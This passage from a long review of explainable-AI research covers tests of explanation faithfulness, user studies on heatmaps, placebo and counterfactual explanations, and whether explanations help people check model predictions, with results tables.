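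Researchers have not settled on a better check. Sun writes that measuring faithfulness remains an open problem, that different tests rely on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

### Why a lay user cannot run these checks

Randomising the weights requires a copy of the network, permission to change it, and the software that draws the maps. A customer with one decision and one map has none of these. The deletion test can work without access to the weights, but the person must run the model many times, read its exact score each time, and choose a suitable replacement for what they delete.

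Even a lay user who knew the published results could not apply them directly to a single map. Researchers usually average these tests over many inputs, so the results describe how a method tends to behave, and individual maps can vary. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The network's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the plain gradient map looked very different. They had searched for the alteration that would change the map most, so small differences between ordinary photographs should change it less. Both maps may also be accurate, since a network's gradients can change sharply between similar images. But a reader who sees only one map cannot tell how different the other would be.

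Experts can also fail to recognize a false explanation. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports an experiment with practitioners, some of whom knew in advance which misleading signals a model might have picked up. It concludes that explanations can reveal a model's reliance on a visible misleading signal, provided the practitioner already knows about that signal. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed that an explanation can closely match a model's outputs while hiding the model's biases, and that such explanations can mislead experts in the subject into trusting the model.

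### Maps that are partly wrong

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much people's understanding suffers as a heatmap becomes less correct. Nobody knows exactly what a correct heatmap for a real network would look like, so the researchers invented both the data and the "AI".

Each item was a jagged curve made of 200 random steps. At a random place on the curve, a program added a peak for class A or a valley for class B, each 30 steps wide. The random steps also formed peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants could not easily spot the added one without help. A heatmap highlighted its location but did not show whether it was a peak or a valley. To make a heatmap less correct, the program slid the highlighting sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct region. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike.

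The 200 online participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and about two thirds reported no technical background. Each saw heatmaps of only one level of correctness. They predicted the class of 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each one, then predicted 20 more with heatmaps but without seeing the AI's answers. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used. Guessing would give an accuracy of .500 on the predictions.

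| Heatmap correctness | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | .237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | .179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | .131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | .125 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because most people were already close to guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was an estimated 6.6 percentage points lower with the 85% correct heatmaps, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

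Of the 51 participants who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. The averages don't show this split. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

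People who predicted the AI accurately did not always describe its rule correctly. Of the 23 most accurate people in the fully correct group, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two named no pattern. Some may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to put the rule into words. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, not the curve beneath it.

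Participants seem to have had only a weak sense that something was wrong with the less correct heatmaps. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% correctness, 40% and 37% still agreed, although their accuracy in predicting the AI was close to guessing. People's ratings of the explanations were clearly related to their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, with correlations of .28 to .43. In the other groups, most correlations were near zero. The exceptions were for helpfulness ratings, at .25 with 85% correctness and .22 with 55%, which Baer and colleagues say were probably due to chance. Among people with faulty heatmaps, those who felt they understood the AI were therefore hardly more likely to predict it correctly than those who did not.

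Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether the faulty ones misled people or just failed to help them. The simulated AI also followed one simple rule and never made a mistake. Real explanation software makes other kinds of errors, and Baer and colleagues say it is unclear where current methods would fall on their scale.

### Explanations with no content

Placebo explanations, which contain no new information, can test whether people notice that an explanation is empty. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used them with chess puzzles about two tactics, forks and pins. When online workers chose a wrong move during practice, a chat box recommended the best one. One group saw only this recommendation. A second group also saw a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew because the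 program always recommended the best move. A third group instead saw a real explanation with the recommendation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

In a later test without help, scored by combining speed with the number of moves needed, people who had seen real explanations did significantly better than those who had seen placebos, but not significantly better than those who had seen no explanation. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or in how much they thought the explanations had helped. Shymanski and colleagues had expected placebos to satisfy people more than no explanation, but they did not, possibly because the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared and this annoyed people.

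Finding no significant difference between ratings does not prove that they were the same. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested directly whether ratings were the same, in an experiment about when Americans should start claiming their state pension. The 189 participants practised on ten invented cases and then answered ten more without help. One placebo explanation was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The real explanation for the same case was that the person would live long, so claiming later would bring higher monthly payments.

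| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebo | 3.05 |
| Real | 2.52 |

The placebo group's error was within half a year of the error of the group given no explanations, while participants given real explanations made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group. Satisfaction with the AI agent, rated from 1 to 7, differed by less than half a point between real and placebo explanations. It was unclear whether the two groups differed in how much they said the explanations had helped. Participants who made smaller errors gave higher ratings on this question, so they may have been judging their own success more than the explanation.

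In both experiments, researchers wrote the explanations to teach people a task, not to describe a neural network. The results show that people can be as satisfied with an explanation that teaches them nothing as with one that teaches them something, but they do not show how people react to false explanations.

Readers sometimes object to a bad explanation. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared explanations of high and low faithfulness for three systems that differed in accuracy. For the medium-accuracy system, unfaithful explanations lowered people's trust, while faithful ones did not. The paper suggests that trust falls when an explanation conflicts with what people already believe about the system. If so, people would probably not object to an unfaithful explanation that matched their expectations.

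### True but irrelevant additions

A display can also mislead people when everything in it is true. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the US test for becoming a lawyer. Its only rule was that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, this model was right 93.7% of the time. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

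All participants saw eight candidates' profiles, the model's prediction for each, and a note on who had developed the model. One group saw only this. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third saw those statistics, charts of the candidate's grades and other features, and the exam results of three similar candidates. The added information was accurate but did not reveal the rule. The similar candidates' results even made the rule harder to notice, because they were real results rather than the model's predictions, and many Black men had passed.

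The three groups had 28, 27 and 28 people. Those who saw all the additions agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups, and followed it more often when it was wrong. They also trusted it more than the group with no additions did, and were more satisfied with the explanation than either other group.

People without the additions rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.8 in each of the other two groups. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups. Of the 28 people without the additions, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out the whole rule, and only three people worked out part of it.

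Correll and colleagues did not include a group that saw a faithful explanation, such as a chart showing that only race and gender affected the prediction. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a faithful explanation would have revealed the model's reliance on race and gender, or whether people would still have noticed it among all the additions.

### Does a false explanation harm people who were not learning from it?

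Making explanations more faithful seems to help some people and make little difference to others. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, nearly half of the participants who saw fully correct heatmaps predicted the AI well. Faulty heatmaps hurt the predictions of people who would have learned from correct ones. Many other participants stayed near chance even with fully correct heatmaps, so faulty ones could hardly have made their predictions worse.

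People can act on an explanation without learning how the model works. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because of missed payments, but a faulty explanation attributes the refusal to her income. She may spend a year trying to earn more and then be refused again. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar danger in court, where a judge might take a convincing but false explanation as the real reason for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

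False explanations have also made people's decisions worse in experiments. Baer and colleagues describe one by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. In another, by Spitzer and colleagues, incorrect explanations of architectural styles lowered people's accuracy both while they worked with the AI and when they later worked alone. These experiments measured how well people did the task, not how well they understood the model, so the harm may have come from trusting bad advice.

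## Checking an explanation by changing the input

A lay user can check an explanation without special software if the model accepts new inputs. The user edits the input, runs the model again and compares the result with what the explanation implied. If an occlusion display shows that "superb" adds 0.4 to a review's score, deleting the word should lower the score by 0.4, and the display is wrong if the score doesn't change.

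Google's What-If Tool lets users edit a model's input and see how the output changes. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a researcher who used it on a model already in service, editing one value after another and plotting how the output responded. Changing one feature that should have mattered never affected the output, and a search of the code found a bug that had kept the feature from reaching the model.

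### What each explanation predicts about an edit

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | A very small change to a feature moves the score by the gradient times the change | A clearly different movement |
| Integrated gradients | Replacing the whole input with the baseline lowers the score by the sum of the credits | A different fall |
| Occlusion | Removing this part alone lowers the score by the amount shown | A different fall |
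| LIME | Removing parts lowers the score by roughly the sum of their coefficients | Large errors across many edits |
| Shapley values | Adding the feature raises the score by this much on average, over all orders | A different average |
| Grad-CAM | Nothing specific | None |
| Anchor | The label very probably stays the same while the condition holds | Frequent changes of label |
| Counterfactual | This changed input gets the other label | The old label |

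Rerunning the network once can show that an occlusion score is wrong, provided the user removes the part in the same way as the software did. It can also refute a counterfactual, or the total of the integrated gradients if the user knows the baseline and can enter it. LIME, Shapley values and Anchor summarize the network's predictions on many inputs, so a single surprising result is only weak evidence against them. Users can't check plain gradients for words this way, because they can't change a word by a very small amount.

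In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021), Ye, Nair and Durrett point out that a user may take a highlight to mean that changing the highlighted part might change the answer. In their example, a model correctly answered "yes" to a question about two films, both documentaries. Integrated gradients and another method highlighted the word "documentary" in both films' descriptions, which suggested that the model had compared the two words. But when the researchers replaced either or both with "romance", the model still answered "yes".

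The edits refute the reader's theory that the model compared the two words, but not the integrated gradients, which describe a path from a baseline and make no prediction about "romance". A third method, which scored pairs of words, looked less sensible at first but better predicted the effects of the edits.

### The argument that a counterfactual verifies itself

Users can test a counterfactual directly because it specifies both the edit and the expected result. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) argues that since the edited input is supposed to get the opposite label, the counterfactual is faithful if a rerun produces that label. With a chatbot, users have to do the rerun in a new session, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) also advises, because the earlier prediction could otherwise influence the new one.

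For the applicant who could have borrowed $4,800 instead of $5,000, the full argument has three premises:

1. She can run the lender's model on the changed application.
2. The changed application is realistic.
3. If the model approves it, this supports the wider conclusion she draws, for example that the size of the loan was the problem.

### Can she query the model?

Most applicants see only one decision and one explanation. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares them to someone turned away from a nightclub. A bouncer who rejects people for their skin colour will give some other reason, and the person at the door can't tell that it is false.

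Le Merrer and Trédan show how a company could do the same with software. It makes its decision with a model that uses, say, nationality. Then it builds a second model that ignores nationality but gives the same answer for this applicant, and explains that model instead. The applicant can confirm only that the explanation fits her data and the decision, which it does. They prove that a user can't rule out this trick from a single explanation given by a remote service. The false explanations must conflict with some of the company's other answers, so repeated queries could expose them, but in a simulation with a neural network and German credit data, the chance of finding a conflict was low.

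An applicant who is given a counterfactual explanation is slightly better off, because she knows which input to try. If she is told that the lender would have approved a loan of $4,800 instead of $5,000, she can apply for $4,800. A refusal would show that the explanation was false. If the lender approves the loan, she still doesn't know whether it would have lent $5,000 to someone of another nationality.

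### Is the edited input realistic?

A model may behave strangely on inputs unlike any it was trained on, so a changed prediction on such an input may reveal little about ordinary cases. Ye and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid deleting words from questions. What remains of the question often makes no sense, so nobody knows what the model should answer. They replaced words instead, but concede that even their example is doubtful, since one of the films was about smoking and a romance about smoking is unlikely.

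Users can't always recognise an unrealistic edit. They can easily change only the income on an applicant's form, but a real person with a higher income might also have a different job, more savings and a longer credit history. The model may give that person a different answer from the one it gives for the edited form.

### What does one flip support?

A confirmed flip proves that this change alters this decision, which is enough to refute a claim that the feature never matters. For example, if changing only the nationality on an application turns a refusal into an approval, the model uses nationality. But a hundred applications that keep their result after the same change don't prove that the model ignores nationality, because the next one could still flip.

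Drawing wider conclusions from a changed input is riskier. Wexler and colleagues give an example from US census data, in which a neural network predicted whether people earned at least $50,000 a year. One person had capital gains of $3,411, and the network gave a score of 0.336 for high income. Raising the gains to $20,000 lifted the score to 0.991 and flipped the prediction. This result does not mean that larger gains always raise the score. The most similar person with a high-income prediction had no capital gains, and a plot of the score against capital gains showed that the network gave lower scores for small gains than for none.

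Users can test a counterfactual explanation by changing the input as it describes and checking that the prediction flips. This doesn't correct a wrong conclusion they have drawn from the explanation, and may even make them more confident in it. One participant interviewed by Xuan and colleagues reasoned that if a counterfactual raises a feature, the feature "must have contributed negatively to the result before". Rerunning the model wouldn't have exposed this mistake, because the prediction would still have flipped.

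### When a careful user gets it wrong

The two-word network shows that an edit with no effect can mislead too. A review contains "great" and "superb", and integrated gradients credit each word with 0.5. A careful user deletes "great" and finds that the score is still 1. She concludes that "great" is irrelevant and that the explanation was false, and she is wrong on both counts. Two more edits would correct her:

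| Edit | Words left | Score | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "great" | "superb" | 1 | "Great" isn't needed while "superb" is there |
| Delete "superb" as well | neither | 0 | The review needs at least one of them |
| Put "great" back | "great" | 1 | "Great" is enough by itself |

A user can test whether a word is necessary for the prediction in that review by deleting it from the full text, and whether it is sufficient by leaving it as the only word of praise. A user who only tries deletions will not learn whether the word is sufficient. Mothilal and colleagues observe that counterfactuals focus on necessity, while other methods tend to focus on sufficiency.

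With two words, three edits cover every possibility. With n words that can each stay or go, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible edits:

| Words | Deleting one | Deleting two | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,575 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | about 10³⁰ |

Deleting every pair of words would work for "great" and "superb", but not for a review with three words of praise when any one of them is enough for a positive prediction. A quicker method is to delete each word once from the full review, then add each word once to an empty one. This takes 2n edits for a review of n words and would have revealed the user's mistake. It fails when the prediction depends on having any two of three words, because neither deleting one word from the full review nor adding one to the empty review changes the prediction. The method also relies on an empty review,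 which isn't a realistic input.

### Editing hotel reviews with live access

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) measured what people learned about a model when they could edit its inputs freely. The 173 crowd workers read hotel reviews that a model had classified as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so participants had few useful beliefs about it to rely on. For each review, they guessed the model's output, then had up to three minutes to lower the model's confidence by editing the text without changing the review's opinion of the hotel. The model's prediction and confidence updated as they typed. Participants averaged 7.5 edits per review over 30 reviews, so each person saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

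Most groups also saw highlighting on the 20 practice reviews. A test review without highlighting followed every second practice review, for a total of 10. The table gives the results for BERT, the study's neural language model.

| Help during practice | Correct guesses (%) | Test predictions flipped (%) | Fall in confidence in the test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
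| Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| Highlighting from a linear imitator | 60.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, plus lists of cue words | 55.7 | 31.6 | 23.6 |

The linear imitator was a simple model trained to copy BERT's outputs. On about 13,700 other reviews, it matched them 88% of the time. The lists showed the imitator's 20 strongest words for "genuine" and its 20 strongest for "fake". Only the group with the lists did significantly better in the test than people without help. Highlighting from integrated gradients helped people during practice, while it was visible, but not afterwards.

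Participants used the highlighting to choose which words to replace. With LIME, two thirds of the first words they replaced were among the top fifth that it highlighted. These edits lowered the model's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear imitator, so many people were following LIME's highlighting with little effect.

The cue words are a global explanation, so they gave people something to try on any review, which may be why the knowledge carried over to new ones. None of the explanations helped people guess the model's output, and even with 225 examples people did only slightly better than chance. Every group had live access, so the experiment can't show how much that access helped.

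### Interactive explanations of linear models

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, compared people who could change the input with people who couldn't. Their 199 crowd workers, 70% of whom reported little or no knowledge of algorithms, studied a linear model that sorted university applicants into four grades from strong reject to strong accept. Some could change any of an applicant's 15 attributes and see the resulting decision, while others browsed fixed examples. Half of each group also saw a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

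The control group answered 4.6 of 12 questions correctly. The table shows how the other groups differed from it.

| Interface | Extra correct answers | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| Fixed examples and chart | 1.34 | 2.7 |
| Editable | 2.31 | 5.2 |
| Editable and chart | 2.87 | 7.1 |

All the gains in correct answers were significant except the gain of 0.55. Averaged over the two versions of each interface, people who could edit the input got about 1.6 more answers right than people with fixed examples and took about 4.3 minutes longer. Cheng and colleagues report differences of 2.06 answers and 4.75 minutes, apparently because that analysis grouped the control participants with those who saw fixed examples and no chart. Being able to edit also raised people's ratings of their own understanding by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but it had no effect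 on trust.

This check is easiest with a linear model, because changing the attributes one at a time reveals the whole rule. Even then, experimenting doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) ran three experiments, each with linear models and 1,296 crowd workers. In two, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Some saw fixed highlighting, while others could change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and see the new prediction.

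People with the interactive version made no better decisions and followed the model's wrong predictions just as often. They took a median of about 12 minutes instead of 7. Still, in the two experiments about defendants, they found the help more useful. They were also more likely to say details such as age or race had influenced them most. Liu and colleagues suspect experimenting may have reinforced existing biases.

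In pilot interviews with 15 people, some participants ignored the controls until prompted, and others played with them at great length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

### Steering an image classifier

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested a related check on photographs of birds. Their classifier compares patches of a photograph with patches of known examples. Users could choose which patches it considered, see whether its answer changed, and then accept or reject its original answer. Across 1,400 decisions, users were right 73.6% of the time when they could choose the patches and 72.7% when they could not, which is not a significant difference. The 18 participants were machine learning experts, so lay users might do worse.

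Participants seem to have been reassured when the classifier's answer stayed the same after steering, even if it was wrong. They correctly rejected a wrong answer only 52.6% of the time when steering left it unchanged, compared with 65.4% when steering led the classifier to the right species. A wrong answer can stay the same after steering because the remaining patches contain the same misleading evidence.

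Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, studied how 24 people with varied knowledge of birds and machine learning reacted to mock-ups of interactive explanations. In one version, six menus each offered two options for a part of the bird, such as a red or blue wing, which made 64 possible images. The paper reports ratings, rankings and interview comments, but doesn't test whether people could predict the classifier's output better.

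Twenty participants found the edits useful for understanding the model in general, but 12 found them overwhelming. In 61 of 72 trials, people changed one part at a time and put it back before trying the next. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that designers might limit users to one edit at a time. That would make each result easier to interpret, but it would also stop users from discovering that "great" and "superb" can replace each other.

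Many people don't experiment at all. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, built a network that recommends moves in the card game blackjack. It first identifies simple facts, such as the total of the player's cards, and bases its recommendation on them. Of 52 lay participants who could adjust these facts with sliders and see the new recommendation, only 23 did so, and 29 of their 243 adjustments changed the recommended move. People agreed with the network more often on moves where they had used the sliders, but they did not play significantly better. The agreement was higher partly because the researchers counted agreement with any recommendation the network had made during that move.

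### What access a user would need

A refused applicant would need a way to submit trial applications that don't count as real ones. She would also need to see the model's score, because if she sees only "approved" or "refused", an edit that brings her close to approval looks the same as one that does nothing.

An applicant can't test a feature she can't see, so the form would have to include every feature the model uses. Companies have reasons to show less. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) notes that counterfactuals partly protect a company's intellectual property because they disclose only selected features. Le Merrer and Trédan add that a company may hide features to stop people gaming the system or to avoid bad publicity. Unlimited trial applications would weaken all these protections.

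She would also have to trust that the trial page runs the model that made the decision. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that cryptographic methods might one day prove this, or that users could pool their results to look for contradictions. Associations already test nightclubs for discrimination in a similar way, by sending several people who differ in only one respect.

Wexler and colleagues had hoped that journalists, activists and civil society groups would use the What-If Tool. But the tool requires a trained model and a dataset, so early on they restricted their audience to people with some experience of machine learning.

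## Using an explanation to check whether the prediction is right

Most people can't rerun the model. They see one prediction with its explanation and have to accept or reject it. For example, someone using a phone app to identify a bird wants to know whether the name is right, and how the network arrived at it matters only if that helps them check the name.

### Two ways to go wrong

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong prediction, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Suppose a network names 100 birds and gets 80 right, and a user has to decide which names to accept.

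| | Name is right (80) | Name is wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 72 | 12 (over-reliance) |
| User rejects | 8 (under-reliance) | 8 |

The user makes 72 + 8 = 80 good decisions, no more than if she had accepted every name. Suppose that explanations make her more trusting, and she accepts 79 of the right names and 17 of the wrong ones. Her total rises to 79 + 3 = 82. A researcher who looked only at the total would see an improvement, even though the user now catches only three wrong names instead of eight.

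A stricter standard is complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either does alone. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, prefer it partly because the usual definitions of reliance depend on luck. If two borrowers submit identical applications and the model predicts that both will repay, but only one does, then trusting the model counts as appropriate for the borrower who repaid and as over-reliance for the other. They suggest judging reliance by whether the model was more likely than the person to be right. But the experiments below judge each decision by its outcome.

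### The argument from verification

Fok and Weld's argument has four premises:

1. To do better than the model, a person has to accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Accepting everything gives the model's accuracy, and ignoring the model gives the person's own.
2. Telling right answers from wrong ones means checking them, which without help can take as much work as solving the problem.
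3. An explanation therefore helps to the extent that it makes an answer cheaper to check.
4. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which doesn't settle whether the answer is right.

They conclude that explanations rarely lead to complementary performance.

Fok and Weld's best example is a maze. If a program reports only that there is a way through, a person has to search the maze to confirm it. When the program also draws the route, the person only has to check that the line doesn't cross a wall. A check this easy is valuable even when the model is poor. They imagine a person who can correctly label 80% of images on her own and a model that gets only 10% right. If explanations always let her recognise the model's right answers, she can accept those and label the rest herself, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

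Even in the maze example, an explanation does not always show whether the prediction is right. If the line runs through a wall, that route is bad, but there may still be a good one. The explanation also has to fit the question. If the program claims that one of three exits is the nearest, a route to that exit does little to show that the claim is right. The person would need to see the shortest routes to all three.

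Suppose a network labels a photograph of a bee-eater "lorikeet", and a heatmap highlights the bird. The heatmap would highlight the bird whatever its species, so it doesn't help a user who doesn't know what a lorikeet looks like check the label. A user who does know can check the label from the photograph alone.

Highlighted text lets users check some predictions but not others, so an explanation's format doesn't determine whether it is enough. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm the answer. But if the question is whether a film review is positive, users can't rely on highlighted praise from the opening lines, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend next year, no explanation could be enough, because nobody can confirm the answer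 today.

### Replies and awkward cases

Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the model's answer. In 21, including the experiments on reoffending by Wang and Yin and by Liu and colleagues, people couldn't use the explanation to check the answer, and people with the model did not outperform both people alone and the model alone. In five, including a maze study, the explanation let people check the answer, and people with the model outperformed both. In the other three, people with the model outperformed both even though the explanation didn't let them check the answer, but so did people who saw only the recommendation and a confidence score.

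The match is impressive, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were out. They also treat ease of checking as a matter of degree and suggest that drawing 90% of the route through a maze might be enough. That makes the theory hard to refute, because anyone can say afterwards that a helpful explanation must have made checking easier. A better test would first measure how long people take to check an answer with each explanation, and then predict which explanations will help.

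One reply is that an explanation can reveal a wrong prediction by showing that the model had a bad reason for it. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and the heatmap highlights something outside the lung, a doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept this but expect it to help only occasionally. Models often make mistakes for plausible reasons. They can also reach a correct diagnosis for a bad reason, which may lead the doctor to reject it. Even when the doctor is right to reject the model's diagnosis, they still have to make one from scratch.

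They also limit the argument to single decisions. An explanation that doesn't help verify a prediction may still help a developer find faults, or help a regular user learn over time when a model tends to fail. But for a single decision, the explanation needn't be faithful, since a drawn route is good evidence regardless of how the program found it.

### Heatmaps against simpler aids

The lorikeet comes from an experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, with 320 lay users and 11 machine learning experts. They accepted or rejected labels from ResNet-34, an image classifier that newer ones have long surpassed. Everyone saw the label, the network's confidence in it, and a definition and three sample pictures of the category. Some lay users saw nothing more. The others also saw one of these aids:

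- a Grad-CAM map
- an Extremal Perturbation map, which marks the small set of pixels that gives the network the most confidence in the label
- a map of the most eye-catching object, from a program that took no account of the classifier
- the three training photographs with that label that the network processed most similarly

About half of the lay users judged ImageNet photographs and the rest judged dog breeds. A third of the labels in the image pool were right, a third were wrong labels on ordinary photographs, and a third were wrong labels on photographs with tiny alterations designed to fool the network. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

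| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, users shown similar photographs did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the map that ignored the classifier. For example, a row of lorikeets shows a blue and orange pattern that the user can see the bee-eater lacks. On dog breeds, users shown similar photographs and users shown Extremal Perturbation both did significantly worse than those shown only the classifier's confidence, and the similar photographs often showed a breed almost identical to the right one. A user who rejected every dog label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group did.

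These averages include far more of the network's mistakes than would normally occur, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for unaltered photographs in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, a simple rule that accepted every label with at least 55% confidence was right 80.8% of the time. Users who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and users with heatmaps up to 88.8%. These results don't fit easily with Fok and Weld's argument, because a heatmap can't verify a label.

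The most likely reason is that people know what everyday objects look like and can check many labels themselves, an ability that premise 2 understates. The heatmaps' added benefit can't depend on insight into the classifier, because users shown a heatmap made without the classifier also beat the rule by about six points or more. These users rejected labels more often than the others, which helped them catch mistakes. On dog breeds, which few people know well, users shown confidence scores or heatmaps did worse than the equivalent rule (81.1%), and only those shown similar photographs did better (82.9%).

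The experts judged ImageNet photographs. The five who had Grad-CAM maps were correct in 68.0% of their decisions, and the six who had similar photographs were correct in 76.7%. The groups were tiny, but their results don't suggest that expertise makes heatmaps more useful for this task.

### Belief in wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) reports 19 studies with 950 crowd workers in total. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and the explanation for one prediction, and said whether they thought the prediction was right. They did not see the names of the species, so they had to judge by the explanation. The studies covered Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image and shows it as a heatmap, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to parts of known examples.

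| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already expects. The studies show that the explanations did little to help participants tell right predictions from wrong ones, but they can't show that explanations raised belief, because there was no comparison group that saw no explanations. Without species names, such a group would have had nothing to judge.

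A second task fits Fok and Weld's fourth premise well. Participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same bird, each for a different species, and picked the one for the correct species. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is about as often as by guessing. On those same mistakes, they identified the network's chosen species 53.6% of the time, so the maps gave them some information about the network's prediction but almost none about which species the bird was.

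People still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate than one with explanations before they would choose it for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points for a high-risk use.

### Labels for false news

Written explanations might help people check predictions better than heatmaps do, because they can state evidence. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, asked 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists to rate the truthfulness of eight news items, first alone and then with help from a simulated AI. Everyone saw the AI's rating. One group also saw highlighted passages and a readability grade, and another saw a short written explanation. The researchers prepared the explanations by hand, drawing partly on fact-checking websites, and deliberately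 made the AI's rating wrong for two items.

With the AI's help, crowd workers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, above the AI's own 75%. Journalists' accuracy rose only from 88% to 89%. But on the two items the AI mislabelled, both groups became less accurate after seeing its output, and crowd workers moved further towards the wrong label than journalists did. Crowd workers also trusted the AI more when its output came with either kind of explanation.

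The paper links blind trust especially to the written explanations, but its comparison for the two mislabelled items pools all three versions, including the one without explanations, so the false label alone could have misled people. It is just as hard to tell what caused the overall gain, which is a case of complementary performance, because people who saw only the rating contributed to it too. The written explanations may have helped more than the highlights. That would be consistent with Fok and Weld, because facts from outside an article can help show whether it is true, while sentences highlighted in the article itself can't confirm it.

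### Answers drawn from a short text

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 participants a task in which the evidence was on the screen. Participants read passages of 125 to 175 words, each with a question and a supposed AI answer, and judged whether the answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong, but the explanation always supported the answer shown. One set of questions was used for highlighting and another for written explanations, and each set had a group that saw no explanation.

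| Explanation | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| *Highlighting* | |
| None | 79% |
| Integrated gradients | 81% |
| A form of LRP adapted to language models | 73% |
| Highlighting by people | 72% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 72% |
| *Written explanations* | |
| None | 73% |
| Written by people | 77% |
| Written by ChatGPT | 68% |
| Relevant sentence copied from the passage | 68% |

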